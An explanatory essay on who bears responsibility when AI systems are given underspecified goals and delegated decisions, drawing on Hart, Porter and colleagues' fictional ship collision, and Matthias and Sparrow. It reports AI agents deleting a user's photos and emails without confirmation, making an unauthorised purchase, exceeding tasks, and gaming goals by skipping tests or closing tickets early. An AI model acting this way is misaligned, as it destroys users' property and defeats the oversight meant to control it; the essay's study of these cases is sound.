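# Who is responsible when AI systems are given underspecified goals and delegated decisions

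## Two features of AI systems and the three parts of the responsibility question

Responsibility for AI, a topic in ethics, law and safety engineering, concerns who has to answer, pay or take the blame when an AI system causes harm, and whose job it was to prevent the harm. Disputes about responsibility for machines are much older than today's software, but two features of current AI systems make them harder to settle. People give these systems goals without full instructions for reaching them, and hand them decisions that a person used to make.

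A small case from February 2026 has both features. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary office files. Claude Cowork is an AI agent, a system that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out, in this case by reading, editing and creating files on the user's computer. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* relays Davidov's account that the agent tried to rename a folder but deleted it instead, along with about 15 years of family photos. The deletion bypassed the computer's trash folder, and ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then pointed him to a cloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such events, lists the case as an allegation.

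If the photos had been gone for good, who would be responsible to Davidov's wife? Davidov set the task, Anthropic built the agent, and the agent ran the command. Each looks like part of an answer, though "responsible" seems to mean something different each time.

### A goal without instructions

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems as often underspecified, meaning that machine learning lets a system reach a goal without explicit instructions, which makes its behaviour less certain than that of traditional software. The term covers at least three situations, which differ in who could have done something about them.

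The simplest kind of underspecified goal names a result but no method. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, give the example "fix a piece of code", which leaves the agent to interpret the task, choose its actions and decide how to report back. They call this unavoidable, and this seems right, because someone who spelled out every step would already have done much of the work. Davidov's request was of this kind. He asked for a tidy desktop, and the agent chose renaming as the method.

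Another form of underspecification arises in training, before anyone uses the system. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines it in terms of the training pipeline. The pipeline starts with a family of possible functions F and data drawn from a distribution P. It picks a function f, called a "predictor", with a low average error on P, written R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. Developers then check the predictor on fresh examples from the same distribution. The pipeline is underspecified when many different predictors would pass this check about equally well, much as x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions. The pipeline returns an arbitrary one of these predictors, which can cause harm because they can behave differently on other data.

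Models with equivalent scores on the ordinary check often behave differently in other conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts off the training process. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary check misses, such as performance on particular subgroups or on a different kind of data. The copies' stress-test results differed in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Misleading training data alone would not explain this, because it should have given every copy the same defect. Such data does cause problems in other cases. One skin-lesion model, for example, relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous.

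*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of models that agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. It adds that even a good score on unfamiliar data may be an accident, and the model can still fail unexpectedly. Both works study predictors, so applying them to an agent that deletes files takes a further inference. But they do establish that a developer can run the standard tests conscientiously and still not know how the product will behave in use. Users cannot solve this problem by writing better instructions.

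A goal can also be underspecified because it leaves out something people care about. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts from Reddit forums about AI agents and sorted the complaints. One user measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Another asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it set the tests to be skipped. Both agents met their goals as written. Safety engineers call the difference between what people want and what they write down the semantic gap. Of the 6,623 complaints, 127 were of this kind, but we can't infer much from this about how common the problem is, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. In a follow-up survey of experienced users, 4 of the 17 people who rated this category had encountered the problem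 themselves.

In those two cases, the missing part of the goal could at least have been noticed. Whoever chose ticket speed as the measure could have asked what else would increase it, but nobody could have asked a comparable question about a random seed. The person who chooses the measure is usually the principal, meaning the person or organisation that delegates the decision and on whose behalf the system acts.

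### From advice to action without approval

Delegation means handing a decision to a system. It comes in degrees, which engineers have graded for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, defined by what is left for the user to do. It applies all five to the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

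| The user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked | Plan and direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan, take over any step |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause, ask for changes |
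| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Say yes or no at those points |
| Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

At the operator level, the agent more or less gives advice. At the three middle levels, it acts under supervision that gets looser down the table, and at the observer level it acts without approval. The approver level is easy to misread, because the user approves only a few steps and the agent takes the rest without asking.

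Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can build a very capable agent that stops to consult its user before each action. If autonomy is a design decision, then the developer who built the system chose the level, and perhaps the deployer who put it to use did too. This matters for responsibility because one can ask them why they chose it, whereas nobody would have chosen a level that simply grew out of capability.

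However, a system can act at a different level from the one people chose. In 2025 a Washington Post columnist, in a piece reprinted by the NZ Herald, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The agent instead bought a dozen for about US$31, including fees and tip, through a grocery account with a saved credit card. OpenAI requires Operator to get confirmation before any purchase, and the company conceded that it had fallen short of its safeguards. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw working on her email and had told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of messages anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The OECD's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) adds that she repeatedly tried to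 stop it remotely and eventually had to intervene physically. Similar behaviour appears in the Reddit collection of Mittal and colleagues, where 498 complaints concern agents that went beyond the task and another 276 concern agents that took a consequential step without asking.

Conversely, a person can formally keep a decision but give it away in practice. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his own rates it benign with high confidence. Although the system only advises him, he defers to its rating and recommends no biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer.

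Some definitions of delegation also include an answer to the responsibility question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines intelligent delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. This makes sense between two people, since an employee who accepts a task can answer for how it went. An AI system can also be given authority, but Porter and colleagues report a consensus that AI systems lack the kind of agency needed to take on responsibility.

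### Knowledge and control

Most classical accounts of moral responsibility set at least two conditions, which Lang and colleagues state as knowledge and control. A person must know enough about what they are doing and have enough influence over it. Ignorance or lack of control excuses only people who are not to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light, unaware that the law forbids it. She is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to know the rule.

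Underspecification mainly weakens knowledge of what the system will do. Davidov could foresee that the agent would move and delete things, but hardly that an attempt to rename a folder would wipe it. Anthropic could know that agents with access to files will sometimes destroy some, without knowing anything about this folder. It is hard to say how much general foresight is enough, and the answer probably changes over time. Davidov later warned others not to let such an agent touch anything hard to repair. A user who has read that warning and then gives an agent access to the only copy of something has a weaker excuse than Davidov had.

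Delegation is the main cause of reduced control. A person who has delegated a decision can no longer hold back at the last moment unless the system stops and asks, or someone is watching and has a way to intervene. Yue knew what was going wrong as it happened, but for a while she could not stop it.

The division is not exact. People who delegate a task also see less of it, and in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, the failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. And it is difficult to steer a system without being able to predict its next step.

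### One word, several senses

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. Deborah G. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints it in full. A sea captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He gets drunk every night of the voyage and is responsible for the loss of his ship with all aboard. He is rumoured to be insane, but doctors consider him responsible for his actions. He maintains that exceptional winter storms were responsible. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court finds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

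Hart used this example to distinguish four senses of responsibility. Role-responsibility is the captain's duty to his passengers and crew. Causal responsibility applies to both the drinking and the storms. Liability-responsibility is what the courts decided, and capacity-responsibility is the soundness of mind that the doctors confirmed. The captain can therefore be right that the storms were causally responsible and still be guilty.

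Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's list for AI and use it in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O." To complete the sentence, one has to specify who is responsible, in which sense, and for what.

**The actor** can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution such as a manufacturer or a regulator. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be responsible only in the sense of being a cause or having tasks. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so they can't have legal duties or be liable. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems can't be morally responsible either, because they are not voluntary actors, in the sense that they cannot choose not to act as they do. The Cambridge handbook chapter also concludes that current machines can't be morally responsible, but on the grounds that blame makes sense only towards someone it can affect physically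 or mentally. It leaves open whether future machines might qualify. Institutions count as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues treat them as moral agents too, in the weak sense that an institution's moral agency consists of that of its members.

**The occurrence** can be one of seven kinds. Three are the decisions, actions and omissions of AI systems, which Porter and colleagues mark with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones. A decision\* is an output such as a classification, a plan or a piece of text. An action\* is a sequence of physical manoeuvres, such as those of a driverless car, and an omission\* is a failure to produce an output. Another three are the decisions, actions and omissions of humans and institutions. The seventh is a consequence, such as a collision, an injury or a loss of property. These definitions suit ships and cars better than office software. An agent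 that deletes a folder performs no physical manoeuvre, so the deletion is best described as a decision\* that the system carried out itself.

**The sense** of responsibility can be causal, role, legal or moral, and the moral sense divides in two. Porter and colleagues don't list Hart's capacity-responsibility separately because they assume the people they discuss have it.

### The conditions for each sense

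*Causal responsibility* has the lowest bar. An actor needs only to be a cause of the occurrence, not the sole or most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. For example, the request to tidy the desktop, the agent's access to the disk, the faulty command and the presence of the folder were together enough to bring about the loss of the photos. Each of these is a cause if the rest would not have been enough without it. By this test Davidov, Anthropic and the agent are all causes. So is a scientist in the Cambridge handbook chapter who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxins and kills her colleagues, though most people would not condemn her for it.

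*Role-responsibility* consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a role. Of these, an AI system can have only tasks. Porter and colleagues give criteria for assigning this kind of responsibility fairly, not conditions for when an attribution of it is true. Whoever assigns the role should state it clearly and fit it to the context. The person given the role should be able to carry it out with the abilities and support they have, and it should not conflict with their other duties. A rule that a human must take over from a self-driving car instantly fails these criteria because it is unrealistic. Requiring an engineer to deliver on time whatever the state of the product also fails, because the task conflicts with the duty to make the product safe.

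*Legal liability* means being open to punishment or to paying compensation, and in this scheme it arises only for consequences. Criminal liability generally requires both prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. For civil liability, Porter and colleagues concentrate on negligence in common law countries such as England, the United States and India. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

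*Moral attributability* means being the author of an occurrence, so that others can fairly ask for one's reasons. It requires that the actor was a cause of the occurrence, could practically have chosen not to be (the control condition), and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition). *Moral accountability* means deserving resentment, blame or a demand for apology. It requires everything attributability requires, plus a failure to meet a moral duty or a general standard of care and respect for others.

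The senses therefore build on one another. Causal responsibility is necessary for legal liability and for moral attributability, which is in turn necessary for accountability. Liability also requires a legal duty, and accountability requires a moral duty or standard. None of these conditions is sufficient, which is easy to forget in practice. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because people associate it so strongly with blame. An investigator who distinguishes the senses can look for causes without accusing anyone. Finding the person whose job it was does not finish the inquiry either, because the other conditions still have to hold.

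The legal links have exceptions. Under vicarious liability, an employer typically pays for an employee's wrong. Under strict liability, as Johnson explains, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make it safe. Such rules can require someone to pay even when nobody is at fault.

Who is responsible depends heavily on which event we ask about. Davidov was a cause of the deletion, but he probably could not have foreseen it in that form, so it is doubtful that the deletion is morally attributable to him. His decision to give the agent access to his wife's files is more clearly attributable to him, because he made it freely and knew what he was granting. Whether he is also accountable for that decision depends on how careful people should be with other people's files when they try out new software, and there is hardly a settled standard for that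 yet. Anthropic's decision to release an agent that could delete files so that they could not be recovered from the trash folder is a third event, with its own causes, duties and reasons.

### Many hands, and possibly none

In the photo case, the list of people is short. It is usually longer, which can create the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a harm that no single one of them can fairly bear responsibility for the whole. The Cambridge handbook chapter illustrates this with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, and someone else had not checked them. The ship was not very stable, the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight, and the designers had not put lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were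 responsible, but it was difficult to work out who was responsible for what, and how much.

Johnson explains that software makes this worse because programs can run to millions of lines, so people divide the work and each handles a piece of something nobody understands entirely. Errors can also enter where the pieces meet. Machine learning adds contributors who could not recognise their own contribution. The findings of D'Amour and colleagues imply that an engineer who picks a random seed for convenience may determine how a medical model treats some group of patients, and ordinary test scores would not show it.

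A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should be morally responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. A gap differs from the problem of many hands, in which responsible people exist but are hard to identify.

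## A fictional ship collision, worked through actor by actor

Porter and colleagues try out their scheme on a fictional ship collision. It involves both features of AI systems, since a classifier meets a situation its training did not prepare it for and no human can step in when it fails. Because they invented the accident, they can stipulate who did what.

### How the collision happens

A crewless cargo ship is sailing between two ports. A human operator usually steers it from a control centre on shore, but it can also sail by itself where the regulator allows it. The operator notices that the ship is on course to hit a conventional ship with people on board. Before the operator can change its speed or direction, the connection drops.

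The ship detects the loss and switches to autonomous mode, so an onboard AI system must now avoid the collision. The system combines data from cameras, radar, echo-sounders and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classifies the obstacles around the ship and passes instructions to the systems that control course and speed. But it is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The developers trained the classifier, a neural network, to cope with a compromised sensor, but only up to a point, and this image is worse than that. The other ship may also be at an odd angle or partly behind a wave. The classifier cannot identify the obstacle in time, and the ship does not turn.

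The crew of the other ship expect it to follow the international collision regulations. A radio-based tracking system gives them its position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it won't change course, they can no longer get out of the way. Several of them die, and a large amount of fuel spills into the sea. Porter and colleagues set the spill aside and ask who is responsible for the fatal collision.

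### Why the classifier could pass its tests and still fail

Porter and colleagues attribute the classifier's failure to underspecification as well as poor maintenance. D'Amour and colleagues illustrated underspecification in 2020 by training ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that was among the best of its time. The BiT copies shared their initial training and differed only in random choices in the last stage. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on versions of them artificially degraded at the highest of five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

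| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

Accuracy fell sharply on most of the degraded images. The copies' scores also varied more. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation on pixelated images was more than 20 times that on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on degraded ones, since the 95% confidence interval for every correlation between the two included zero, although tests with 50 and 30 copies could have missed a modest correlation. So a manufacturer could not have found the most robust copy by comparing ordinary test scores. New hardware can have a similar effect. Ten copies of a model that detects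 diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera not used in their training data than on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues count only the differences between copies as evidence of underspecification, not the general drop. Porter and colleagues use the word more loosely, and their classifier's failure could be of either kind. The distinction matters for blame because anyone who tests one copy on degraded images will discover the general drop, but people who test one copy and install another, for instance after retraining the model on newer data, can miss the differences between them. A manufacturer that tested the exact version it installed, on images as bad as the ones in the scenario, would have discovered the problem in either case.

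Later work has complicated these numbers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied after removing the luck of a particular test set. The standard deviation was only 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which differs markedly from the training data. The pattern is the same but much smaller, and he could not explain it. The benchmark *WILDS* (2020), which tests models on realistic changes of conditions, mostly did not find the pattern. Its average standard deviation, excluding two datasets with naturally noisier scores, was 2.6% under changed conditions and 2.0% under familiar ones. The gap may be small because *WILDS* supplies training data from several sources, plus a set of unfamiliar examples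 for choosing between models. If so, shipbuilders might get similar results by collecting images from many ships and in many kinds of weather.

The accuracies in the table are also out of date. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of degraded image no longer challenges models trained on huge web collections, which already contain plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. Accuracy dropped again on six stranger distortions created for the paper and varied widely between models, but the best models now matched or beat the best human observers.

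Random seeds can still matter a great deal. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that keep adjusting their parameters in use. They aren't given the right answers, so they adjust to make their own predictions more confident. Five runs of one such method, identical except for the seed, were almost equally confident by the end, but their accuracy on heavily blurred images ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Keeping several adjusted versions and combining their predictions improved results by a few per cent. A classifier that fails on a badly degraded image is therefore still plausible in 2026, though developers have better ways to make this less likely.

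None of these experiments involved ships, where cameras are only one source of information. According to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), one common type of radar detects other vessels reliably at long range in bad weather, although it is less precise about small objects. Salt on a camera lens would not affect radar. Many vessels also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, and the crewless ship could presumably have received such a signal from the other vessel. So the scenario seems to need another fault, which Porter and colleagues don't discuss. Either the system relied too heavily on its cameras, or it located an object by radar but held its course because it could not tell what the object was. Both would be design choices that someone at the manufacturer or its supplier could be asked about.

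### Which events caused the deaths

The causal step uses the NESS test, by which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply it to the salt on the lenses, we first list conditions that were actually present and that together were enough for the collision:

1. The ships were on a collision course.
2. The connection dropped before the operator could steer away.
3. Salt covered the lenses.
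4. The classifier could not recognise a ship through that much salt.
5. The crewless ship held its course unless the classifier recognised an obstacle.
6. The other crew understood what was happening too late to get out of the way.

Then we remove the salt and check whether the remaining conditions are still enough to produce the collision. They are not, because with clean lenses the classifier could have recognised the other ship in time. The salt is therefore a cause, and so is the owner's failure to have the lenses cleaned. By the same test, the lost connection and the manufacturer's decision to approve the collision-avoidance system are also causes. Without that approval, conditions 4 and 5 would not have held. The colour of the hull is not a cause, because the other conditions are enough without it.

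The NESS test counts both the salt and the rain as causes, even if each was enough by itself to defeat the classifier. The set above contains the salt and leaves out the rain, and within that set the salt is necessary. Likewise, the rain is necessary in a parallel set that leaves out the salt. If we asked only whether the collision would have happened without the salt, the owner could claim that the salt made no difference, because the rain would have defeated the classifier even with clean lenses. One could say the same about the rain, and neither would be a cause.

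Porter and colleagues concede that the test may not be enough on its own when two events share a cause. A storm might cut the connection and also cover the lenses in salt, which could make it look as if one had caused the other. For such cases, they suggest more sophisticated methods, such as asking what would change if someone intervened on one event alone. In a real accident, investigators would also have to find out whether clean lenses would have helped, perhaps by running the recorded sensor data through the classifier again with a clear image in place of the salty one.

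The NESS test works less well for omissions. Suppose the operator never warned the crewed ship, although a prompt warning would have given the crew enough time to react. Under the test, the missing warning is then a cause of the deaths, but so is the silence of any nearby boat that could have radioed the crew. We would not normally list every silent bystander among the causes of an accident, and the operator differs from them mainly in having a role that might include giving warnings. We therefore need some idea of who had which duties before we can decide which omissions to include in the analysis. Porter and colleagues start with causes but say one can also start with roles, which is probably the better order for an accident that consists largely of omissions.

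### Who had which duties

Porter and colleagues assume that six actors had legal duties to prevent events in the chain that led to the collision: the operator, the owner, the manufacturer, the communications provider, the sensor maker and the technology company that developed the collision-avoidance system.

The operator's main job was to steer the ship clear of others. This became impossible once the connection dropped, and the role couldn't fairly require something the operator was unable to do. The operator might still have been able to warn the other ship through another channel, but it is less clear that this was part of the job, because the scenario doesn't include any instruction to do so. If the control centre's procedures never mentioned it, some of the fault lies with the people who wrote them. The operator might still have had an ordinary moral duty to warn people in danger.

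The owner had to inspect and maintain the cameras and operate the ship sensibly. Salt is one of the most foreseeable hazards at sea, so this duty was clear and achievable.

The manufacturer had to install the cameras correctly, tell the owner how to look after them and decide whether the collision-avoidance system was safe to use. How far the owner is at fault depends partly on how well the manufacturer did these things. If the manual warned that salt can blind the system and that the ship must not sail autonomously with dirty lenses, an owner who ignored the warning would have little excuse. If the manual only recommended regular cleaning, the owner may not have realised how much depended on it, and more of the fault would lie with the manufacturer.

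### Civil and criminal liability

The families of the dead could sue for negligence. The owner's neglect of the cameras looks like the clearest breach of a duty of care. The operator can hardly have breached a duty by failing to send a control signal, since nobody could have sent it. Failing to raise an alarm could be a breach if the operator's duty covered warnings and a warning would have worked.

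The case against the manufacturer is harder to prove if it concerns the AI system, because so many parties contributed to the system that tracing its failure to any of them could be extremely complicated. Porter and colleagues expect that a claimant might therefore pursue those who designed, made or maintained the cameras, which is much easier. In their version, the claimant wins a product liability claim against the manufacturer. The verdict would compensate the families, but a court could reach it on the cameras alone, without learning why the classifier failed. People who want to prevent another collision would still need to find that out.

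Criminal charges are also possible. Porter and colleagues use British law, under which a person can be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter and a company of corporate manslaughter. Both offences require a gross breach of the duty of care, which might include ignoring months of reports about useless cameras but probably not a single missed cleaning. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 adds offences for owners of dangerously unsafe ships, and for owners, charterers and managers who operate a ship unsafely.

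Another offence fits the scenario better, because it doesn't require a guilty state of mind. Under 1996 regulations, if a ship breaks the collision rules, its owner and anyone "responsible" for its conduct may be guilty unless they can show that they took all reasonable precautions. It isn't obvious who is responsible for the conduct of a ship that steers itself. If the remote operator counts, an operator who lost the connection and didn't raise the alarm would struggle to show that they had taken all reasonable precautions.

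### Who is morally responsible

The missing control signal and the missing alarm also differ morally. The operator had no control over the missing signal, so the deaths are not attributable to the operator on that basis. They may be attributable to the operator's failure to raise an alarm, if the operator could have raised one and could foresee what would happen otherwise. If staying silent also breached a moral duty, the operator is accountable and deserves blame. Both omissions belong to the same person and contributed to the same deaths, but whether the operator is responsible depends on which omission is being considered. Judging them separately matters because people often blame the nearest human for a failure of the whole system, and because someone who has cleared the operator over the signal might forget to ask about the alarm.

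The owner could have had the cameras cleaned. Porter and colleagues think the owner could probably also have foreseen that neglecting them would raise the risk of a collision in autonomous mode. The ship was built to take over when the connection failed, which only makes sense if people expected that to happen. This weakens any defence that the cameras did not seem critical because the ship normally had a human operator. On the facts given, the owner's moral accountability is the easiest to establish.

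For the manufacturer, the relevant event is the decision that the collision-avoidance system was safe enough to install. Porter and colleagues ask whether the people there were free to decide otherwise or acted under duress, and whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that the system's inevitable mistakes might lead to a fatal collision. Given the research described above, no manufacturer can plausibly claim not to know that classifiers do worse on degraded images. It could not have foreseen this particular ship behind this particular wave, but we don't usually require that much detail. Someone who drives with worn brakes is responsible for a crash even if they didn't know where it would happen. So the knowledge condition is probably met, but the manufacturer deserves blame only if it also fell short of a duty or standard.

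### When has an engineer done enough?

Porter and colleagues ask when the engineers have fulfilled their role of making the system as safe as possible, given that no such system can classify every obstacle correctly. They leave the question open, and add that regulators may have to clarify how much uncertainty is acceptable. This gap is serious because a negligence claim over the AI system and the manufacturer's moral accountability both depend on the answer.

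One possible standard is for the system to be at least as good as a human lookout. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this is achievable for recognising objects in distorted pictures. But their human observers were 19 students who saw each picture for two and a half seconds in a laboratory, which is different from keeping watch on a ship. A system can also match people on average and still miss a ship that any sailor would have noticed.

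Engineers could instead have to show that the system passes tests for all foreseeable conditions. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the application, and Liu and colleagues describe formulas for producing suitable images. For haze, the formula is g(x) = f(x)t(x) + A(1 − t(x)), where f is the clear image, t is the share of light that gets through at each point x, A is the brightness of the atmosphere and g is the hazy image. A tester can lower t step by step and note where the classifier starts to fail. Similar formulas exist for rain, snow and low light, but a crust of salt would presumably need its own.

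Such tests would be clearly better than ordinary ones, but they don't settle the matter. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's score on one stress test is often a poor predictor of its score on another, so good results in haze don't show that the system can handle salt. They also consider it a major challenge to design tests that cover the possible failures well. Liu and colleagues list benchmarks for restricted visibility among the field's open problems, so engineers may not have an established test to use.

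A more promising standard applies to the whole ship. Engineers who cannot make the classifier perfect can still decide what the ship does when the classifier is unsure, such as slowing down or sounding a warning. By this standard the manufacturer in the scenario probably did not do enough, since the ship had radar and still held its course. But someone would have to choose how unsure the system must be before the ship slows down. Too low a threshold would cause so many delays that the ship would be useless, while too high a threshold would eventually lead to a collision. How many delays are worth one avoided collision is a value judgement, and the method provides no way to make it.

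### What else the user has to decide

The result also depends on which events the user thinks to include. The missing alarm is part of the analysis only because Porter and colleagues asked whether the operator could have done anything else. They leave out regulators and certification bodies to keep the diagrams manageable. In a real investigation, the choice of where to stop could determine who escapes attention, and some of the people making that choice may work for one of the companies involved.

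The user must then weigh the actors against each other. Porter and colleagues expect many of them to share moral responsibility, and suggest that those with more control might bear more of it. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't produce the shares a court would need to divide the damages. The actor with the most control also may not be the one most at fault. The manufacturer had the most control over how the ship behaved in autonomous mode, but the owner's mistake was more obvious and would have been easier to avoid.

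Finally, the user has to decide how far to look inside the companies. Porter and colleagues allow an event to be attributed to an institution at first if it is unclear who within it acted. But they also hold that a company's moral agency reduces to that of its members, so blame for the manufacturer should eventually pass to the people who approved the system. If a dozen people approved it and each had seen only part of the test results, the problem of many hands arises again inside the company.

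## Autonomous weapons and the argument that nobody is to blame

Several people were negligent in the ship collision, so the difficulty was dividing the blame among them. Some philosophers think an AI system can also cause harm for which nobody is to blame, even if a person who did the same thing would be a criminal. The argument began with ordinary machines such as lifts, but it is hardest to dismiss in the case of weapons.

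### Machines that learn in use

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how we usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user, according to who has control. By using a machine, the user accepts responsibility for the results as long as it works as its operating manual specifies. If it doesn't, the maker is responsible. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the candle's owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

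A machine that keeps learning does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines office lifts that adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Even a proof that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum would not help predict this particular wait. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors, because learning by trial and error requires making some.

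The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. So it is not fair to hold anybody responsible for those things.
4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis.
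5. So society has to find a way to deal with the gap in its moral practice and its laws.

Matthias supports the claim about control by describing how programmers gradually lose it. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect it and correct mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer its contents from tests. If it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. And if it is an agent that acts out of its makers' sight, they may not hear about a fault until much later.

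Matthias's examples don't all support his argument equally well. One is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and took less care to avoid false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits. But the developers knew that false alarms would happen and preferred them to missed cancers. Although they couldn't control the individual diagnosis, they did control the policy that produced it, and they could defend that policy to a patient who had been frightened for nothing. Much of the later debate is about whether control over a policy, or over a risk, is enough to make someone responsible.

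### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The aircraft bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much or because the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues:

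1. It is ethical to use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does.
3. We cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. There is nobody else.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons.

The opening premise comes from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that covers conduct during a war. Sparrow thinks an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. And if nobody could identify who was behind war crimes, prosecutions would stop and wars would become worse. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible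 to hold anyone responsible.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but the weapon can attack the wrong targets without any negligence on their part. They may have warned the army that this sometimes happens, in which case those who use the weapon anyway accept the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may come to make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

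The obvious alternative is to blame the officer who sent the weapon. Officers who order artillery fire are responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because they accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks this comparison holds for the cruise missiles of his time but fails for weapons that really choose their own targets. An officer's orders influence but do not determine what such a weapon does. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the danger of punishing officers for decisions they did not control.

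Much of the argument depends on what "autonomous" means. If it only means that nobody can predict exactly what the weapon will do, the comparison with artillery holds, because nobody can predict exactly where a shell will land. If it means that the weapon acts on ends of its own, as a person does, then the weapon itself begins to seem responsible. Sparrow needs a meaning between these two, and he explains it by comparing the weapons to child soldiers. Children make decisions that their commanders don't control, yet they don't understand enough to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

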